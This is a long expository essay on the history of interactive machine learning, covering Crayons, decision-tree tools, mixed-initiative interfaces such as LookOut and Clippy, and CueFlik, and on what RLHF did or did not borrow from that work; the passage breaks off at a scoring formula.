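# Interactive machine learning before 2017 and what training from human feedback took from it

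## What interactive machine learning is, and what influence would mean

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a model in quick cycles, in which a person gives the model some input, sees how its behaviour changes, and corrects it. Researchers in the field of human-computer interaction developed the practice from about 2001. Many of them wanted people with no background in machine learning to be able to build models for their own purposes.

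Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a later and much better-known method of training models on human judgements. It helped turn language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from programs that continue a piece of text into assistants that answer requests. Interactive machine learning and RLHF both depend on what people tell a model about its output, and both have to deal with people who are inconsistent, get tired and do not always know what they want. The two could share these features without one having influenced the other, so showing that RLHF took anything from the older field requires historical evidence.

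### Labels, classifiers and queries

Suppose a woman has 10,000 photographs and wants to find the ones that show her dog. She could use a classifier, a model that assigns each item to one of several classes, here "dog" and "no dog". She gives 300 of the photographs a label, which states the class each one belongs to. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers match her labels as closely as possible. If this works, the classifier also sorts the other 9,700 photographs. Anyone whose input trains a model is a teacher. She is also an end user, because she is training the model for her own use.

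Some labels help more than others. If two hundred of her three hundred photographs show the dog asleep on the same sofa, the classifier may do badly on pictures from the beach. Active learning deals with this by letting the model choose which items the teacher labels. Each request for a label is called a query. A common rule is to query the item the model is least certain about, perhaps a brown blur that could be a dog or a cushion. In *Power to the People*, a review of interactive machine learning, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) note that active learning has reached a given accuracy with fewer labels in tasks such as text classification and object recognition, where developers often paid people to answer queries over long periods.

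The theory assumes that queries are answered by an oracle, an idealised teacher who is always correct and consistent and never tires. But the dog's owner may hesitate over a picture that shows only a tail, call it "dog" the first time and "no dog" an hour later, and lose interest well before the queries run out.

Interactive machine learning can use active learning, but *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) describes the user as the main driver of the process. The software may select some items for review, but the user still controls how the model behaves overall. So the owner can ignore the brown blur, look at what the classifier currently gets wrong, and decide that the beach pictures need attention.

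### From meetings to a loop

In the traditional workflow, end users never work on the model directly. Machine-learning specialists collect the data, choose the features (the measurable properties of each item that the model works from), select a learning algorithm, tune its settings and test the result. Based on the results, they often return to an earlier step. End users supply data, answer questions about their subject and comment on what the specialists show them.

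The 2014 review illustrates this with a biochemistry project that its leader, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana, described in a workshop talk in 2013. The aim was to group proteins by structure, as a step toward a taxonomy, using clustering, in which an algorithm groups items by similarity without labels supplied in advance. The specialists computed a clustering and showed it to the biochemists at a meeting, where the biochemists objected, for example, that two proteins should not be in the same cluster or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then carefully adjusted the clustering to respect these constraints and recomputed it, but the biochemists could not see the effect of even a brief comment until the next meeting. In an earlier draft of the review, Amershi and colleagues say the project began in 1998 and took substantially longer than anyone had expected, because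 the biochemists' knowledge could reach the model only through the specialists.

Caruana and his collaborators later wrote algorithms that let people add constraints themselves and look through many alternative clusterings in one sitting. The story is one project leader's recollection, told at a workshop on interactive machine learning, and it is good evidence of what frustrated people about the traditional workflow. Because it includes no measured comparison of the old and new procedures, it does not show that faster cycles produce better clusterings.

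Amershi and colleagues write that interactive updates differ from traditional ones in being rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after a person's input, each input changes only one particular aspect of the model, and each change is small. In a long traditional cycle, the specialists alter several things at once, and the users may come back to a drastically different model.

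The photograph collection shows why the marks matter together. When the owner labels four beach pictures, the classifier's guesses on the other beach pictures change within a second, so she can connect the change with what she did. The sofa pictures stay as they were, so she can see that she has not broken anything. If the labels were a mistake, she has lost only a few seconds. People can therefore steer a model by trial and error without understanding the algorithm. However, an algorithm that must respond at once often gives up some accuracy for speed, and the user may need more rounds to make up the difference.

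A quick loop also lets the model's output shape what the teacher does next. The draft of the review gives the example of Pandora, a music recommendation service. A listener who "likes" one song and then gets a run of songs by the same artist may start "liking" other artists to broaden the selection. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought the term into human-computer interaction with Crayons, a program in which people trained an image classifier by painting on pictures. Dudley and Kristensson point out that feeding all the brushstrokes from a finished session to an ordinary learning algorithm in one batch would produce the same classifier, but without the loop the person would not have known where to paint. The loop helps when users are unsure at the start what they want, or when nobody can collect the labels beforehand.

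In *Interactive Machine Learning*, the slides of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Knox sets two conditions for the term. A person must observe the result of learning and provide input that affects further learning, and must provide that input deliberately, as a teacher. A website that rearranges itself according to its visitors' clicks does not meet the second condition, because the visitors are only trying to use the site.

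### RLHF in outline

RLHF for a language model starts with a model that can already follow requests passably. People read a request with two or more of the model's answers and mark which answer is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how good people would find it. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Lambert calls this the canonical recipe in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised through 2026) and treats it as one part of a longer series of training stages.

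The teacher in this procedure is usually an annotator, a person paid to label, rate or compare items for someone else's model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. The contractors judged the model's answers to requests that came mostly from customers. The paper acknowledges that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. A customer who disliked an answer could not correct the model and watch it improve.

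The timing differs too. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular language models, and a typical small contract delivers it in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developers hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. People's judgements do alter the model in a cycle, but the pace is closer to that of the biochemists' meetings than to that of Crayons.

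There are exceptions. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, though companies differ in whether they train on the replies or only use them to compare models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training language models on ordinary conversations with their users, along with a summary of each user's preferences drawn from that person's history. This makes the end user a source of training data again, but not always a teacher in Knox's sense, since someone who rephrases a request because the first answer missed the point may not be trying to train the model.

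*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classes RLHF as a sub-field of interactive reinforcement learning and places it at the intersection of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. But it covers only methods in which training does not wait for the person's feedback and the person need not be continuously present, so "interactive" describes a much looser arrangement here than it does for Crayons. The classification describes similarities between methods, so it is not evidence of what their designers had read.

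### Borrowing, common ancestors and independent arrival

An earlier field can stand in at least three relations to a later one that resembles it.

Documented borrowing is the most direct form of influence. Researchers adopt a method or a finding and leave a record of having done so. The best record is an explicit statement. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology follows two earlier OpenAI projects, one on continuing text in a given style and the other on summarising. The designs also match, and there are people in common. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 method of learning rewards from human preferences, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper. All three kinds of evidence agree, so the borrowing is not in doubt.

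Any one of them alone is weaker evidence of influence. Brad Knox, for instance, co-wrote the 2014 review, taught the MIT course and wrote a dissertation on learning from human-generated reward. Lambert names TAMER, a system from that research, among the first with an approach similar to modern RLHF. Knox's career shows that the two literatures were connected, but only the designs and what later authors wrote about them can show which ideas passed between them.

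Two fields may also look alike because both drew on something older. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) presents RLHF as a combination of once-distant fields, including the philosophical study of human values, the theory of optimal decisions and behavioural economics. Active learning is a closer ancestor. Kaufmann and colleagues call the human labeler an oracle and recommend active-learning techniques for choosing queries that save the labeler effort. The 2014 review uses the same word, but to object that users are people, not oracles. An RLHF system that queries people about its most uncertain cases may therefore not have taken the idea from interactive machine learning, since both could have taken it from active learning. References in both fields to the same older work point to a common ancestor if that work already contains the features they share.

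The remaining possibility is independent arrival, in which separate groups meet the same problem and reach the same answer. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, the direct forerunner of RLHF, in 2011. Amershi and colleagues warned in 2014 that researchers in interactive machine learning could duplicate each other's work because different fields often had their own names for it, such as "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" and "socially guided machine learning". Close dates, separate reference lists and different terms for one idea are all evidence for independent arrival.

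Findings about people are especially easy to reach independently. If labelers really do change their standards as they work, anyone who watches them for long enough will notice. A shared design choice can be stronger evidence of influence, provided that the problem did not force it. Two systems that both show the user some output have little in common, but an odd and unnecessary detail that appears in both is hard to explain without copying. Researchers who study citations reason the same way about misprints. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) explains that when the same wrong page number recurs in many reference lists, authors probably copied the reference without reading the paper. So a citation, like a shared finding, can exist without much influence behind it.

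### What a missing citation can show

The opposite case, influence without a citation, is common enough that researchers have measured it. In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop crediting its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of scientific papers for phrases that refer unmistakably to one discovery, and counted the papers that used the phrase without citing the original work. They found 343 topics in physics with such hidden citations. On average a founding paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, though they consider their figures for individual papers provisional. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely a mention was to include a citation (a correlation of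 about −0.61).

Papers also credit earlier work indirectly, by citing something else that cites it. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined most closely, around 60 percent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another work that cited the original, often a review, a textbook or an application. Indirect credit matters for RLHF because its papers tend to cite their immediate predecessors. The related-work section of the InstructGPT paper traces the method to the 2017 work and to uses of human feedback in dialogue, translation and story generation. It mentions neither Crayons nor the 2014 review. These citations show which predecessors the InstructGPT team had in mind, but not what had influenced that earlier work.

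The physics results carry over only partly, because they concern celebrated discoveries with distinctive names, which authors leave uncited because every reader knows them. Few people in machine learning would have thought a user study of an image classifier well known enough to leave uncited. Hidden citations of this kind can also be found, since the discovery's name appears in the text. If a paper doesn't cite an earlier field, uses none of its vocabulary and has no author who worked in it, that is some evidence that its ideas were developed independently. The ideas could still have come from a conversation, a lecture or a half-remembered article. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) endorses the general point that authors draw on more knowledge than their reference lists show.

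## The 1990s: when software should act, ask or wait

Before interactive machine learning had a name in human-computer interaction, researchers in the field argued about how much software should do on its own. Some wanted programs that learn a person's habits and act on them, while others wanted better tools for people to do things themselves. The argument led to a rule for when a program that is unsure what its user wants should act, ask or leave the person alone. The same problem later arose with robots that ask their teachers questions and language models that can ask a user to clarify a request.

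### Agents and direct manipulation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory publicly debated the matter twice in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and see the result at once, through actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible. One of his examples was a display of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, plotted as dots by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. His team took some odd yellow lines in the display for a bug, but clicking on them showed that police in one county had brought in all these young people on the same day on the same narcotics charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent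 to anticipate every pattern that people can spot in a tenth of a second.

He cared most about responsibility. He argued that people who can predict what an interface will do feel in control of it and will take responsibility for the decisions they make with it, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer.

Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as those interests change. Her laboratory's Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell one to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price. Maes argued that people now used computers to reach the World Wide Web, which was too big and disorderly for anyone to lay out on a screen, and that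 many of the new users had no training. She also argued that people with too much to do delegate, and said that even a perfect interface for repairing car engines would not make her want to repair her own.

Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said that users must be able to bypass an agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive algorithms could be useful below the surface, as in a car engine, provided the controls stayed predictable. For both, the case for automation depended partly on what happens when it goes wrong. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had concentrated on uses in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman answered that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will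 do tend to switch it off in an emergency.

Maes's own group had already built email and calendar agents that let users control how much they delegated (Maes and Kozierok, 1993, *Learning Interface Agents*). The agents stored what the user did in each situation, predicted the next action from the most similar past cases, and gave each prediction a confidence score. Above a "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it carried the action out. Users chose both thresholds for each kind of action and could set them higher for actions that were hard to undo. They could also teach the agent deliberately, for instance by making up an email from a certain sender and dragging it into a folder. Such teaching is close to interactive machine learning as later researchers understood it, though the agents learned mostly by watching the user.

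The evidence that such agents helped was limited. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) tested its agents on invented meeting requests and responses for a hypothetical professor, her director and six students. The agents became better at predicting the responses, but their wrong predictions affected no real users.

### LookOut

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, cites the debate in the opening paragraph of *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) and proposes combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software may take the next step. Horvitz gives twelve principles for designing one and illustrates them with LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program.

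When a user opened a message, LookOut's classifier estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, taking into account when the sender wrote it, so that "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It then opened an appointment with the details filled in, which the user could correct and save. If the probability was lower, LookOut first asked whether the user wanted help, and if it was lower still, LookOut did nothing. The user could always start LookOut by clicking an icon.

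Under the principles that concern uncertainty, software should estimate how likely each of the user's possible goals is, ask when the answer would settle something important, and attempt less when it is less sure. If LookOut could not find a definite time in a message, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Other principles limit the damage from a wrong guess by making help easy to refuse and results easy to correct. In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked the questions aloud. It left if the user said "go away", and it made an apologetic gesture and vanished if the user did not respond.

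Attention matters because even a useful suggestion can come at a bad time. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. They waited longer on longer messages, though the delay levelled off for very short and very long ones. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers of help until the user had probably finished reading.

### Deriving the thresholds

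Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, here scheduling a meeting. Each combination of the software's action and the user's goal has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. The values below are illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

Ideally, the software shows an appointment when the user wants one and does nothing otherwise. A question takes a moment to answer, even when the user welcomes it. The worst outcome is an unwanted window that covers what the user was reading.

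The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is:

- Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p
- Wait: 0.2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

The software should take whichever option has the highest expected utility. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p of about 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p of about 0.78. So the software should wait when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. At p = 0.5, for example, acting is worth 0.5, waiting 0.6 and asking 0.75. If asking were impossible, the software would switch from waiting to acting at a p of about 0.56.

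Now suppose the user is busy, which lowers the value of asking by a further c, whatever the answer, to 0.7 − c + 0.1p. The lower threshold rises to (0.3 + c)/0.9 and the upper one falls to (0.7 − c)/0.9. With c = 0.1, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.67. With c = 0.2, the two thresholds meet at 0.56, and for any larger c the software should never ask.

Other circumstances also change the thresholds. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does less harm on a large screen. If that raises the value of acting needlessly from 0 to 0.4, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.78 to 0.6. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm.

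Horvitz's three options resemble those Maes and Kozierok had offered six years earlier. His paper cites a later article by Maes but does not credit her with the thresholds, and he had been applying decision theory to software since the 1980s. His derivation adds a reason for where to put each threshold.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace. They could also skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. This was easier, since few people could say whether a needless question is worth 0.7 or 0.6, but setting a threshold still implies a judgement about utilities. Someone who wants LookOut to ask at any probability above one third is treating a needless question as half as bad as a welcome one is good. An earlier Microsoft prototype had a control that was easier to use, a slider that users could push towards "bother me less"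 or "bother me more" whenever advice appeared. Horvitz compares it to a volume knob in *Lumiere Project*. Users could set it by how annoyed they were, without thinking about utilities.

The probabilities are harder to fix by hand. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the messages it gives a probability of 0.8 lead the user to schedule something. If only half of them do, then with the utilities in the table, the software still acts each time and gets an average utility of 0.5, when asking would have given 0.75. An error that doesn't cross a threshold is harmless. For example, if the classifier gives 0.9 and the true probability is 0.99, the software acts either way.

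LookOut's training data could have led to such an error. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Suppose that only one in ten of a user's real messages is relevant. If a message has a probability of 0.8 when half of all messages are relevant, its features are four times as common in relevant messages as in others. In the real inbox the odds start at one to nine, so those features raise them only to four to nine, a probability of about 0.31. A classifier still based on the even split would give 0.8, and LookOut would open an appointment when the best choice is to wait. Horvitz gives neither the real proportion nor a test of calibration. LookOut could retrain on the user's own email, which might correct the problem. The paper does not measure whether people were better off with LookOut.

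The rule also treats each decision separately, although a tenth question in an hour may annoy someone far more than the first. The utilities leave out the lasting benefit of an answer, which could serve as a label and improve the classifier. Active learning accounts for the value of the label but not for the interruption. A learner that queries whatever it is least certain about will query at p = 0.5 however busy the teacher is, because the method assumes an oracle that can be questioned without being disturbed. A system that learns from real people has to weigh both the value of the label and the disruption to the person.

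### The Office Assistant

Microsoft had evidence about the harm bad advice could do before it released the Office Assistant, the animated helper whose best-known form was a paperclip called Clippy. The evidence came from the Lumière project, which produced the prototype with the slider. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 conference paper reissued online, describes a study in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

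The experts could work out what people were trying to do, though often with difficulty. When their advice was wrong, users still took it seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts read this activity as confirmation of their guess and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more cautious. A program that learns by watching its user could make the same mistake, since people may do something only because the program suggested it.

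The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated the probability that the user wanted help, and offered it only when that probability exceeded a threshold the user had set. Office 97, which went on sale in January 1997, left this feature out. According to Horvitz and colleagues, its Assistant used their probabilistic models only when someone asked for help, and a simpler set of rules brought up unrequested tips. Horvitz writes that when his team heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

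The most notorious tip appeared when someone typed "Dear" and a name at the top of a document. The Assistant displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter, with an offer of help. The guess was probably right most of the time, but the p in the rule is the probability that the person wants help with the letter, which may be far lower. Even users who accepted the help got little from it, because it opened a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this prompt "the mistake" in *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*.

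Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001. Microsoft (2001) said the new version was so easy to use that nobody needed the paperclip. The people involved disagree about what went wrong. Sinofsky recalls that the researcher behind the probabilistic technology blamed the Office team in *The Economist* for using too little of it. Sinofsky thinks the technology itself was inadequate, because Office had too many commands for anyone to infer reliably what a user needed. He also remembers many people praising the Assistant in early tests, and technical users wanting to switch it off at once.

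Both explanations fit the decision rule. Software that ignores how disruptive a tip is will show tips too often, and if it estimates p poorly, it will show them at the wrong times even with a carefully chosen threshold. Office 97 did not include the version that weighed this disruption, so the paperclip's failure doesn't show whether people would have put up with one that did.

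## 2001 to 2003: training a classifier by correcting it

The software assistants of the 1990s learned mostly by observing people who were focused on other tasks. Soon after 2000, two research groups built tools for people who wanted to build a classifier. Both groups called this interactive machine learning, but they gave users different tasks.

### Drawing a decision tree by hand

A decision tree is a classifier that puts an item through a series of tests. Each test sends the item down one of two branches, until it reaches an end point that assigns it a class. Normally an algorithm chooses the tests, using labelled items. Ware, Frank and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers*, had people choose the tests instead.

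Their program, which became part of the University of Waikato's Weka software, shows the labelled items as dots on a plot of any two features the user picks. The user draws a polygon around a group of dots, which sends the items inside it down one branch and the rest down the other. The user can then open either branch, choose two more features and draw again. The user can also let an ordinary learning algorithm finish a branch, as Ware explains in *userClassifier*, the program's documentation.

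A University of Waikato course demonstrates the program on small pieces of photographs, whose classes include brick, sky and foliage. One feature is how high up the piece was in the original picture. A user who expects the sky to be near the top can look for it there and draw a line around it, while an algorithm has to learn the pattern from the examples.

When a few features were enough to predict the class, users' trees could compete with those of the best learning algorithms of the time, even if the users were not experts in the subject. The algorithms did better when the class depended on many features in combination. For example, if the safety of a drug dose depends jointly on the patient's age, weight and kidney function, a plot of any two of these may show safe and dangerous doses mixed together, with no obvious boundary. The number of plots also grows quickly as features are added.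 Twenty features make 190 pairs, and the user has to choose among them again at every branch.

Ware and colleagues also constructed a problem in which a user with relevant knowledge built a much more accurate classifier than the algorithms did. Because the problem was artificial, it shows only that such cases are possible. Gary Tam and colleagues later found an example with real images. They compared ways of building decision trees to tell bubble charts, treemaps, parallel-coordinate plots and bar graphs apart, with 222 features to choose from. The trees that people built with visual tools did better than automatic ones when the training examples were few and unevenly distributed, perhaps because a person who already knows what a bar graph looks like needs fewer examples of one.

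According to *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start* (2022), only five people took part in the Waikato experiments. The same article describes a later evaluation of the program with 50 university students who had studied machine learning for seven weeks. This evaluation confirmed several faults in the interface. The program showed only two features at a time and never suggested where to split the data, and users had to leave the plot to see the tree they were building. The bars meant to help them choose features were too small to compare easily. People's poor results on complicated data may therefore be partly due to this interface as well as to human limits.

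In their 2000 working paper, Ware and colleagues had named a "symbiosis" between the user and the learning algorithm as the next challenge. In their own program, the two mostly worked separately, with either a person or an algorithm choosing the tests in each part of the tree. In Crayons (2003), the user and the algorithm worked together throughout. The algorithm built the tree, and the user corrected it by adding labels.

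### Painting a hand

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University made Crayons for designers of camera-based interfaces, in which a person might control a computer by moving a hand or pointing a laser at a wall. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), they assumed that these designers could use a visual programming tool but knew nothing about image processing or machine learning. The hard part of programming such an interface is finding the hand or laser spot in the image, and the rest is much like programming for a mouse. Anyone can see the laser's red spot in a picture, but a program has trouble finding it because the laser is too bright for the camera to record properly, other objects in view may be red, and cheap cameras add noise. In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting a classifier written by hand could take weeks or months.

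To build a hand tracker in Crayons, the designer loads pictures of hands and creates two "crayons" of different colours, one for skin and one for background. The designer paints a few strokes on the hand and a few on its surroundings, which labels the pixels underneath, and then has Crayons train a classifier. Crayons colours the whole picture according to the classifier's output. The designer sees the photograph, the paint and the output as overlaid layers, and can adjust the transparency of the paint and the output.

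In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier finds the rough shape of the hand but labels too much of it as background. The designer paints some of the missing parts as skin. The second classifier gets most of the hand right but wrongly labels some of the background as skin. The designer corrects this with a few strokes of the background crayon, and the third classifier separates skin from background fairly well. The designer then moves on to the next picture and corrects any errors there. Fails and Olsen call this a "paint, view, correct" loop. When the designer is satisfied, Crayons exports the classifier for use in a Java program.

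Fails and Olsen name the Visual Apprentice, a tool by Jaimes and Chang for building classifiers of video scenes, as the most similar earlier work. It contained many of the same ideas but did not show users the classifier's answers as they worked. They also mention interactive evolutionary computation, in which people's judgements guide an automated search for better designs. Their 33 references do not include Ware and colleagues, which is some evidence that they arrived at the idea independently. Both groups used decision trees and called their approach "interactive machine learning", but the shared name is weak evidence of a connection because it is an obvious description that two groups could easily choose separately. Fails and Olsen's companion paper, "Interactive Machine Learning", has 509 citations in Scopus.

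### A weaker learner that responds in seconds

Fails and Olsen wanted Crayons to produce a new classifier within one to three seconds, so that designers would not lose their train of thought. This was difficult because painting creates labels quickly. Twenty pictures of 320 by 240 pixels contain more than 1.5 million pixels. Designers painted only where they saw a need, but still labelled around 100,000 pixels.

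Crayons also had to compute many features, since its users could not be expected to know which ones mattered. It started with six values for each pixel: red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For each value, it took the pixel and its eight neighbours, then the totals over a 3×3-pixel square and the eight squares of that size around it. It did the same with 9×9 squares, then added one 27×27 square. That makes 28 measurements of each value, or 168 altogether, close to the roughly 175 that Fails and Olsen give.

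The larger squares help to distinguish a small red spot from a red shirt, which a single pixel cannot do. Adding up their pixels one at a time would be slow, so Crayons used a known shortcut called an integral image, a table that records, for every position in a picture, the total of all the values above it and to its left. The total for a rectangle of any size can then be calculated from only four entries in the table.

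Three to fifteen features were usually enough for a task, and the learning algorithm had to find them. Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks because they took far too long to train. Nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a pixel by finding the most similar labelled ones, need almost no training, but give irrelevant features as much weight as useful ones and slow down when there are many examples. Boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, chooses features well but was also too slow to train.

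Decision trees suited the problem because building one mostly consists of choosing features. At each step, the algorithm looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. For example, if 50 skin pixels and 50 background pixels remain, a threshold on redness might put 45 skin pixels and 5 background pixels on one side, while a threshold on brightness might leave 25 of each on both sides. The algorithm would choose redness and then repeat the search within each branch. The finished tree leaves out any feature that never helped separate the classes.

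The search for thresholds was still too slow. With 100,000 labelled pixels and 175 features, the first test alone could have up to 17.5 million possible thresholds. Fails and Olsen therefore had Crayons search only the middle fifth of the pixels, ranked by their value for each feature, so every test sends between 40 and 60 percent of the pixels down each branch.

Even splits keep the tree shallow, which makes it quick to build and use. Repeatedly halving 100,000 pixels leaves single pixels after 17 tests, whereas removing only one percent with each test would take more than 1,100. Speed in use mattered because the finished classifier had to process a whole picture in under a quarter of a second to follow a moving hand.

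The drawback is that the best threshold may lie outside the middle fifth. Suppose the laser spot makes up the brightest 2 percent of the painted pixels. A single test could separate the spot from the rest, but Crayons could not use that test. At best, it could keep the brightest 40 percent, then the brightest 40 percent of those, and so on. After four tests, the branch would still hold 2.56 percent of the pixels, and more than one in five of them would not belong to the spot.

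Fails and Olsen report that trees built with the restricted search performed comparably to those built with a full search. They accept that the restriction makes the algorithm a weaker learner, but argue that designers still get a good classifier sooner because they can correct its mistakes quickly. They write that the key lies in "optimizing designer judgment rather than classifier predictions". For Crayons, they cared more about how quickly the classifier reflected what the designer had just painted than about how well it handled new data, the usual measure in machine learning.

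This trade depends on having someone there to make the corrections. Nobody is painting when the finished hand tracker is used in a new room with different lighting. Fails and Olsen suggest adding pictures of the new situation and correcting those, or later using the painted pixels to train a more robust classifier with a slower algorithm. Like the finished tracker, a reward model in RLHF works without someone correcting it as it goes, since it scores large numbers of answers. Its developers therefore have good reason to choose the strongest learner they can, even if it takes much longer to train.

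### Five users and four tasks

Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on four problems that they had previously solved with conventional programming. They labelled every pixel in a set of pictures by hand and made a version of Crayons that compared each new classifier's output with these labels. Five people with brief training worked on each problem until their classifier agreed with the hand labels on 98 percent of the pixels.

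| Task | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 min 28 s | 7 min | 5 min 20 s |
| Paper cards on a table | 1 min 25 s | 3 min 35 s | 2 min 30 s |
| Robot car on a carpet | 27 s | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 2 s |
| Laser spot | 11 s | 1 min 56 s | 39 s |

Everyone reached the target on every task, which is good evidence that people with little training could use the tool. Fails and Olsen estimate that Crayons is at least a thousand times faster than programming a classifier by hand. For skin, that implies about 89 hours of programming, or eleven working days; they had said that such work could take days, weeks or months. But they did not time any programmers on these pictures, and the Crayons times do not include collecting the images. They also had no comparison group that used Crayons without seeing the classifier's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the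 feedback loop from that of labelling by painting.

The 98 percent target was also much easier to meet for some tasks than for others. In a picture of 320 by 240 pixels, 2 percent is 1,536 pixels, the area of a round laser spot about 44 pixels across, or around a seventh of the picture's width. If the spots were smaller than that, a classifier that labeled every pixel as background would have met the target. Users could see whether Crayons had found the spot and probably kept going until it had, although the target did not require it. Skin covers more of a picture, so the longer times for that task are probably a better guide to what Crayons could do.

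Fails and Olsen noticed that people who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted a lot before generating each new classifier. People who tried to outguess the algorithm were also slower. Four of the five participants said they had concentrated mainly on what the classifier was getting right and wrong. Some painted carelessly but still got a satisfactory classifier.

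The advantage of frequent cycles is plausible, but the five users chose their own way of working, and the quicker ones may have been better at the task for other reasons. The test also favoured users who asked for a new classifier often, because Crayons checked for 98 percent agreement only when they asked. A user who asked less often could have painted enough to reach the target and go on for another minute without knowing it.

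Users outside the experiment would not have had this signal, because a designer who already had correct labels for every pixel would have little need to paint any. In *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a master's thesis from the same university, Pace points out that Crayons gave users no guidance on which pixels to label or when to stop. He tested seven active-learning methods for choosing pixels, in simulations and with users. The three he designed for Crayons did about as well as the others with much less computation. He also proposed a display showing users where the classifier was most confused.

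Pace then compared four ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy, so that users could tell when it was good enough. Three traditional methods were ineffective in Crayons. One likely reason is that such methods often test the classifier on labels held back from training. In Crayons, a held-back pixel may come from the same brushstroke as hundreds of training pixels and look almost identical to them, so the classifier can do well on the test and still fail on parts of the picture that nobody has painted. The fourth method reused the calculations from Pace's active-learning techniques and was a better guide to when the work was finished, both in simulations and with real users.

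## 2008 to 2011: how users judge and revise the models they train

Crayons users decided for themselves which pixels to label next and when to stop. Two later projects studied how people make these decisions. CueFlik, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, let people train rules for sorting the results of an image search. Wekinator, from Princeton University, let musicians train a computer to turn gestures into sound. Both teams cite Fails and Olsen, and the CueFlik team also thank Horvitz for discussions.

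### A rule learned from examples

Someone who searches the web for "stereo" may want product photographs but get many other kinds of pictures too. Adding keywords may not help, since visually similar images can have very different keywords. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that lets the user supply examples instead. The user picks some images that fit and some that don't, and CueFlik learns a rule from them that sorts up to 1,000 search results by how well they fit. The user adds examples until the order looks right. The rule also works on later searches, so a "scenic" rule trained on pictures of mountains can sort pictures of water.

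CueFlik gives each image a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

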